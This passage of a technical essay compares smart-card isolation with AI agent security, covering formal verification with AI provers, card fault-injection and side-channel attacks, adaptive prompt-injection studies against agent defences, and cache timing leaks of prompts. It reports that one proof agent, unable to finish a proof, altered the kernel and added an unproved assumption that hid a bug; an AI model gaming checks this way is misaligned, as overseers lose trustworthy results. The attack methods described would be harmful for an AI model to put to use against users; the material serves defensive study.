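A smaller kernel could take over isolation. seL4 is a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C that provides only basic functions, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, its original verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines per line of C. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe proofs that extend to the machine code, which removes the need to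 trust the compiler.

In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, which shows that the seL4 kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). Earlier proofs for the same processors covered correct behaviour and protection against unauthorised changes. Together, the proofs cover the separation that a Java Card firewall should provide, but between programs instead of objects.

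The travel assistant's operator could run the payment tool and the travel skill's script as separate programs on seL4, so that a fault in the script would not spread to the payment tool. But seL4 provides no file system or network software, so the operator would have to add them or run Linux in a confined part of the system.

Until recently, the confidentiality proof also required a fixed timetable for the whole life of the system. If one program's activity could change when another runs, the second could learn something about the first from the delay. Since June 2026, seL4 has been able to load different timetables for different phases of operation, but an agent that starts tools whenever it needs them still does not fit easily into a timetable set in advance.

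### Systems software verified with AI

The effort needed to verify seL4 long supported the view that only very small programs could be proved correct. AI has quickly changed the cost. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps to show where language models were struggling. In July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that AI could prove seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 individual goals for $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees, or about $100 to $200 per line of C. The estimate uses an average price from mathematical benchmarks, and the paper warns that program proofs may cost more.

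*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guided AI agents, mainly Claude Code, which wrote the proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the project took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework. Unlike the Thales proof, this one covers the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

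Nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify. Verifying it exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. In one case, the kernel did not clear the processor's instruction cache, so the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier program. Each correction changed the compiled binary, and an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Such quick repair could matter for agent runtimes, which developers change far more often than a card maker changes a virtual machine.

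| Software | Code | Proof text | Proof lines per code line | What was proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemalto's Java Card software | About 20,000 lines | Over 117,000 lines | About 6 | Formal models of the design | People matched the model to the C code correctly |
| Thales's virtual machine | About 8,000 lines | 40,000 lines by hand, 745,000 in total | 5 by hand, 93 in total | The C source, with some alterations | Applets have passed bytecode verification, and the compiler works |
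| seL4 | About 8,700 lines | About 200,000 lines | About 23 | The C code and, in further work, the machine code | The hardware behaves as expected |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | About 1.6 million lines | About 240 | The compiled kernel | The description of the hardware and the proof checker are correct |

The ratios are not comparable measures of difficulty. The xv6 total includes proofs about programs that run on the kernel and a machine-generated description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents also spelled out many steps that a person would leave to automatic search, because the longer proofs were faster to check.

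Kaashoek and Zeldovich's bigger proof shows that a program cannot corrupt the kernel, but not that one program cannot learn another's data. seL4's confidentiality proof is closer to what is needed to isolate the purse from its neighbours on a card, or the mail tool from the travel skill.

### How far size is still an obstacle

Other projects have used AI to verify ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, adds that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, compared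 with about 180 per instruction for the xv6 proof.

The difference is partly in what the proofs establish. Anthropic started with existing tests that feed random data to each library and look for crashes. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. It also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points. They assume a particular model of the processor and Linux. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, so nobody had to write a separate description of what each one should do.

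*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another proof built with AI and expert guidance. The proof covers a complete Linux program for common desktop and server processors, including the standard C library it uses.

These results weaken the argument that a large trusted computing base cannot be checked. At Anthropic's ratio, a proof that a program the size of GCOS III, Anderson's example, does not crash would need at most about 10 million lines, and Claude has written longer proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude produced 13 million lines in 11 days for a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But an operating system has many parts that interact, so its proof may grow faster than its code. At xv6's ratio, a proof for all of Linux would need about 11 billion lines, about 60 times the total for the 123 libraries.

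Deciding what to prove was the slow part of the xv6 project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing which concepts to use in them. When verifying the file system, for instance, the agents reasoned about individual bytes on the disk until the researchers made them define files and directories. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

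### Which parts have something to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do. Several parts of an agent platform can have one.

| Part | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | It allows a call only if a rule permits it | Whether the rules are right |
| Interpreter for the agent's plan | Each result carries the labels of all the data used to compute it | Whether the original labels are right |
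| Agent runtime | Every tool call passes through the policy engine | What a tool does on its supplier's servers |
| Small kernel | One component cannot read or change another's memory without authorisation | What components tell each other through permitted messages |
| Language model | Its software carries out the arithmetic correctly | Whether it follows the right person's instructions |

*AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* lists Amazon's Cedar as a policy engine that has already been formally verified. According to OpenNET, Anthropic had AI write an interpreter for part of Python and used the verification tool Verus on it. A similar proof for CaMeL's interpreter could show that no program from the planner can avoid the label checks. The project behind the Lean proof assistant gives a commercial example of verified software, a component of Amazon's privacy tools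 with over 12,000 lines of proof (Lean, 2026).

The last row of the table is different mainly because nobody has a formula for the property to be proved, and less because of the language model's size. The travel assistant's developer can't simply require that the model never obey an instruction in an email, because the user may ask the assistant to do what an email says. The developer would have to define which instructions the user meant to include, for every possible email and request. Without that definition, a faster prover would not help.

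A proof can still cover a system that contains the model if the proof assumes nothing about the model's output. The xv6 proof treats untrusted programs this way. A user can run any program in a sandbox, and the theorem allows that program to print anything on the screen, but guarantees that it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it already had open when it started. For the travel assistant, the equivalent theorem might be that no text from the model can cause a payment above €400 without the user's approval, though the model could still choose a bad hotel for €300.

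### What cheaper proof leaves unsolved

Someone still has to make sure that the theorem means what the developer intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which AI translated a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI specified that x must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable.

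The same could happen with a security property. A developer might prove that every payment to a verified payee stays below the user's limit. If the payment tool never marks a payee as verified, the theorem is true but applies to no payments, so it protects nobody.

The xv6 project had an error of this kind. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk each time. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. In another case, an agent that could not prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid a bug.

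A reader who wants to check the main xv6 theorem can ignore most of the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq has checked the proofs. But the theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, more than two-thirds the length of the kernel, and on about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough for people to analyse. With machine-checked proofs, the theorem's statement also needs to be short enough for people to understand.

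The description of the software can be wrong as well. If a language model reads an agent runtime's code and writes a formal model of it, the proof applies to that formal model, which may leave out an error case. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which AI-written descriptions of real systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. A proof about the compiled program avoids this problem. Developers who must use a separate model can run it and the program on the same inputs and compare results, although this catches only some differences.

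Proof checkers can have faults too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers so users can check a proof with more than one. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, but faults in the compiler used to build it could still affect it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has yet run these tests systematically.

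A proof about software depends on a description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official description of the RISC-V processor because they could not complete the proof. The description allowed one processor core to restore access to a piece of memory just after another core had withdrawn it. But a proof cannot show that a particular chip differs from its description, or that someone has disturbed the chip while it was running.

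## Testing the boundary by attack, in software and in hardware

A proof covers only a description of the software, so evaluators also attack the finished product. On a card, they attack both the firewall and the chip. Researchers who test AI agents mostly attack the model with text, and their results depend heavily on how persistent the attacker is.

### Testing the firewall on real cards

In *Testing the Java Card Applet Firewall*, Mostowski and Poll checked whether real cards follow the specification's firewall rules. They used the same eight cards, from four manufacturers, that they also tested with ill-typed applets. Their test program consisted of three applets, two of which shared a firewall context. A computer sent the applets commands to attempt one access after another. A card passed a test if it allowed a permitted access or refused a forbidden one with the correct exception.

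Only five of the eight cards could run the tests. The applets would not install on either card from manufacturer C, probably because the on-card verifiers ban shareable interfaces. They also would not install on manufacturer D's card, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Four of the five cards that ran the tests broke at least one rule.

| Card | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
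| A 211 | It threw the wrong exception when it refused access to an array | None |
| B 211, B 221 | A library method tested an object's type before checking who owned the object | An applet could find out whether another company's object was an AID |
| A 221 | It answered "false" instead of throwing an exception when an applet asked whether another company's object was shareable | None, because the applet learns the same thing either way |
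| A 221 | It applied the rule for creating CLEAR_ON_DESELECT arrays to CLEAR_ON_RESET arrays as well | Some legitimate applets might not work |
| A 221 | It allowed calls to a server applet that was in use on another logical channel | An applet built for one session at a time could receive a second request in the middle of the first |

Mostowski and Poll considered only the last deviation unsafe. It could matter to a purse applet that receives a call from another applet halfway through a payment, but they thought it was unlikely to cause a real problem. They also tried to trick the runtime's privileged methods into reading another applet's data, and failed on every card.

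In the slides for *Java Card Applet Firewall Exploration and Exploitation*, the researchers rate one card, B 22, as fully compliant. It was the only card on which they found no broken rule. One test was inconclusive because the card halted when its stack overflowed, so they could not check whether it would have restored the right firewall context. B 22 was also one of the two cards on which an ill-typed applet could change the registry of AIDs.

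Mostowski and Poll had planned to build a formal model of the firewall to prove applets secure. The small deviations made them question the model's value, because a proof based on the specification may not hold on a card that departs from it. They could not find out why the manufacturers' testing had missed the deviations, since only licensees have access to the official test suite.

### How hard evaluators attack a card

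Certification involves more determined attacks. Oracle's profile adds the vulnerability analysis AVA_VAN.5 to EAL4 because payment and identity cards have to work in hostile environments. According to *Scheme Note 11* (2013) from CSEC, the Swedish certification body, the text of AVA_VAN.5 differs from that of the level below only in requiring the product to resist an attacker with "high" rather than "moderate" attack potential.

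ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains how to measure that potential in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide for evaluators. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, skill, information, cards and equipment it requires. They score it once for developing the attack and again for repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions.

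Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a way to make a card skip a security check, and another expert can then repeat the attack in a few hours. Both use specialised equipment but need only public information and a handful of cards.

| Factor | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
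| Number of cards | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The attack scores 22 points. A card meets AVA_VAN.5 only if every practical attack scores at least 31, so this card would fail. If the attackers also needed closely guarded design documents, the score would rise by 11 points to 33, and the attack would no longer make the card fail. Repeating an attack generally scores nothing if the first attacker has extracted a master key that all the cards share.

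ENISA expects the testing to take about three person-months for a new chip, and one to three for a card platform built on a certified chip. Evaluators do not have to test attacks that seem to need more than the required attack potential. CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) classifies these as residual vulnerabilities. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is therefore evidence that an attack would be difficult, but not that none exists.

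### Disturbing the chip

Several physical limits make a card easier to defend. The processor and memory share one chip, so an attacker cannot tap wires between them without opening it. Only one firewall context is active at a time, so a hostile applet cannot run alongside the purse and observe it. The small memory holds little software. Commands arrive through the reader's contacts and, on some cards, a wireless link. Many chips also have sensors that detect unusual voltage, clock frequency, temperature or light.

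An attacker can take the card to a laboratory and disturb it while it runs. In fault injection, the attacker briefly changes the voltage or clock signal, or shines a laser on part of the chip. According to ENISA, this can change a value on its way from memory, make the processor skip an instruction or reverse the result of a test.

The firewall depends on such a test. If the processor skips the instruction that refuses an access, the access goes ahead even though the code is correct. The fault does not need to work every time, since one success in 100 attempts may be enough. ENISA describes how an attacker could combine faults with hostile software to steal another applet's key:

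1. The attacker disturbs the chip while it is sending data, so that it sends extra memory contents. These help to locate the key.
2. A second fault bypasses the check on who may load applets, and the attacker installs a hostile one.
3. The hostile applet uses type confusion to make a reference to the key.
4. The applet calls a method of the key, and another fault stops the firewall from refusing the call.

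The second step is difficult because loading takes several commands and the attacker has to inject a successful fault during each one. A failure usually means starting again.

Software can detect some faults. For example, a card may keep a counter that only goes up, so that it can reject copies of old messages. If an attacker lowers the voltage as the chip writes a new value, the memory may store it so weakly that the attacker can later return the counter to an earlier value. ENISA suggests also storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the counter, so that the card can detect when the two no longer match.

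### Listening to the chip

A side channel reveals information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. The password check in TENEX, an early operating system, had a timing channel because it compared a password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. By measuring how long a refusal took, an attacker could find each character in turn instead of guessing the whole password at once. A check that always takes the same time closes this channel.

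A chip's power consumption can reveal a cryptographic key. An attacker records the chip's power use during many operations, guesses part of the key and calculates the values the chip would have handled if the guess were right. If the recordings vary with those values, the guess is probably correct, and the attacker can work on the next part of the key.

A common countermeasure is masking, which combines each secret value with a fresh random number before the chip uses it, so no single point in the recording depends on the secret alone. But ENISA warns that attackers can defeat some masking by combining measurements from several points. Attackers can also train a neural network on recordings from a similar card whose key they know, then use it to interpret recordings from the target. Evaluators have to determine how much harder masking makes the attack.

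A proof that the virtual machine computes the right result does not cover its power consumption.

### Attackers who adapt to an agent's defences

Someone can attack an agent without a laboratory, by rewriting a message and trying again. Early tests instead used a fixed set of planted instructions, so a defence could score well by recognising familiar wording.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

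These defences were mainly meant to recognise hostile text or make the model ignore it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in the newer defences, which check an agent's actions, was also premature, because their developers had tested them the same way as the earlier ones.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both types. The attacker is a language model whose only feedback is whether an injection worked. It uses its earlier attempts to predict what kind of defence the agent has, then writes a new version of the injection. It has only six rounds for each target. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

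| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier removes text that looks like an injected instruction | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A language model cleans the text before the agent reads it | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier, as in PIGuard | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | The agent may make only tool calls that fit the user's request, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

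The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, the system of rules for tool calls. Adapting the attack did not help against Progent. CaMeL, which tracks labels on data, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text that the agent needed.

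PIGuard let 17.3% of adaptive attacks through when the user specified an action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the tasks on a to-do list. An attacker's instruction in such a document can look like one more task. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE each let through at most 11% of the attacks for every kind of request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, checks where a tool call's arguments came from.

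### Stronger models as attackers

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist fixed attacks much better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks collected from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection had been solved.

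They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a user's task and the last tool result contains a planted instruction to do something unrelated but harmless, such as recording someone's pulse during a task about booking a tutor. An attack succeeds if the model calls the requested tool with almost exactly the requested arguments. The researchers chose harmless actions to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, since it may refuse a harmful action simply because it recognises the harm. Individually harmless steps can also add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

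The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes and their best attempts, and each agent could test 20 versions, 320 in total. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
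| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have found no failures. To interpret such a score, readers therefore need to know the attacker and the number of tries, much as ENISA's points depend on time and equipment. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever a better attacking model appeared, even if the agent had not changed.

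For these tests, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the extra defences that surround Gemini in Google's products. In a smaller test with the defences on, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 tries per scenario. An existing open-source attack succeeded in two. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training a model to resist attacks.

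### What 1,000 successful tests can establish

Suppose the travel assistant's developer runs 1,000 randomly chosen tests and the assistant never makes an unwanted payment. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

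p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If the assistant handles 10,000 calls a day, that could mean 30 daily failures. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and to lower it to one a year, about 11 million.

This calculation holds only if real requests resemble the tests, but an attacker looks for unusual ones. If one in every million possible emails makes the assistant pay a stranger, a set of 1,000 random tests has about a 0.1% chance of including one. An attacker who finds one that works reliably can send it to every user of the assistant. The assistant's failure rate on those emails is close to 100%, even though the developer's bound was 0.3%.

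More attempts also help the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, and in another 21 by attempt 320.

A deterministic check is different because it always gives the same answer to the same input. If the payment tool's program refuses any amount above €400, neither rewording the email nor repeating the request changes the result. The program could contain a mistake, but the developer can correct it or prove that there is none. Fault injection could also make the check fail occasionally, but the attacker would need access to the machine, which the sender of an email does not have.

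### Caches shared between users

Many AI components run on hardware shared by unrelated users. Before a language model produces a reply, it converts the text in its context window into intermediate values. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, stores these values in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them for every new word. Two requests that begin with the same text produce the same values for that text, so a server can save work by reusing that part of one user's cache for another user.

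This reuse can create a timing channel like the one in TENEX. If the server already holds the values for the beginning of a request, the reply starts sooner. An attacker can send a guess at the beginning of another user's request, time the reply and then extend the guess. *AgenTEE* cites *I Know What You Asked* (2025), by Guanlong Wu and colleagues, on prompts that leak through shared caches. It adds that an attacker who could read a cache directly might reconstruct an agent's hidden instructions, and one who could change it might alter the model's behaviour without changing the visible text.

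If the travel assistant shares a server, its operator can give each user a separate cache to prevent leaks through reuse. The server must then reprocess common text, such as the assistant's standing instructions, for each user. The operator could share the cache for that text alone if it contains nothing secret. Cards avoid this problem because applets take turns and the runtime clears the data they leave in shared working memory.

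### Protected areas of a processor

A server's operating system can normally read all of the server's memory, so separate caches do not protect users from it. Some processors therefore offer protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that even the operating system cannot read. On phones and similar devices, AgenTEE uses these areas to run an agent's runtime, its inference engine and each outside application in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own memory.

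Before a supplier sends its secret instructions or model to one of these virtual machines, it asks the processor's trusted firmware for a signed attestation of the software running there. The virtual machines also check one another before they exchange data through protected memory. This design suits suppliers who distrust one another, as those on a card do. It also reduces the trusted computing base. A firmware component of about 27,000 lines enforces the separation, so nobody has to trust the 300,000-line hypervisor, the program that usually manages virtual machines.

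AgenTEE used a prototype on a small development board because no commercial chip had the necessary Arm technology when it was built. Protection added less than 5.15% to the total response time compared with ordinary processes. One test agent, a trip planner, took about eight minutes to write an itinerary using the larger of two small models, with or without the protection. A faster processor would shorten the wait, but the test does not show how the design would perform with a model large enough for a modern assistant.

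The design also leaves two of the attacks in this section unsolved. A planted instruction can still reach the model through an approved channel, and AgenTEE's threat model excludes physical attacks and processor side channels.

Physical attacks on similar technology have proved fairly cheap. TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, used a device costing less than $1,000, connected between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypted the memory, but the same data in the same place always produced the same encrypted result, which revealed repeated values. The attack extracted cryptographic keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected and receive the secrets meant for a genuine one. The attack needs physical access, so the main danger comes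 from whoever owns or maintains the server.

### Copying the card's physical limits

An AI deployment could copy some of the limits that protect a card, but each has a cost.

| Limit on the card | What an AI deployment could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One chip for processor and memory | Give each user or sensitive component its own machine | Machines stand idle between requests, and a large model still needs memory outside the processor |
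| One active firewall context | Run one component at a time and clear the cache and memory before the next | Users wait longer, and the server can no longer save work by processing many requests together |
| Little memory | Keep context windows short and delete notes after each task | The assistant forgets useful details and has to ask for them again |
| Few channels | Send all traffic through one gateway and block every other route | The assistant cannot use a new service until the operator has approved it |
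| Tamper resistance | Keep the most valuable keys in a secure element and lock the servers away | The chip is far too small to run the model, and users have to trust the staff who can reach the servers |

A secure element would suit the payment tool because payments need only a key and a few simple checks. The chip could require the user to confirm any payment above €400 on a separate device. An attacker who controlled the whole agent runtime would still have to attack the chip to extract the key or raise the limit.

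The chip would also have to keep a running total of payments, and that total would need the same protection against faults as any other counter on a card.
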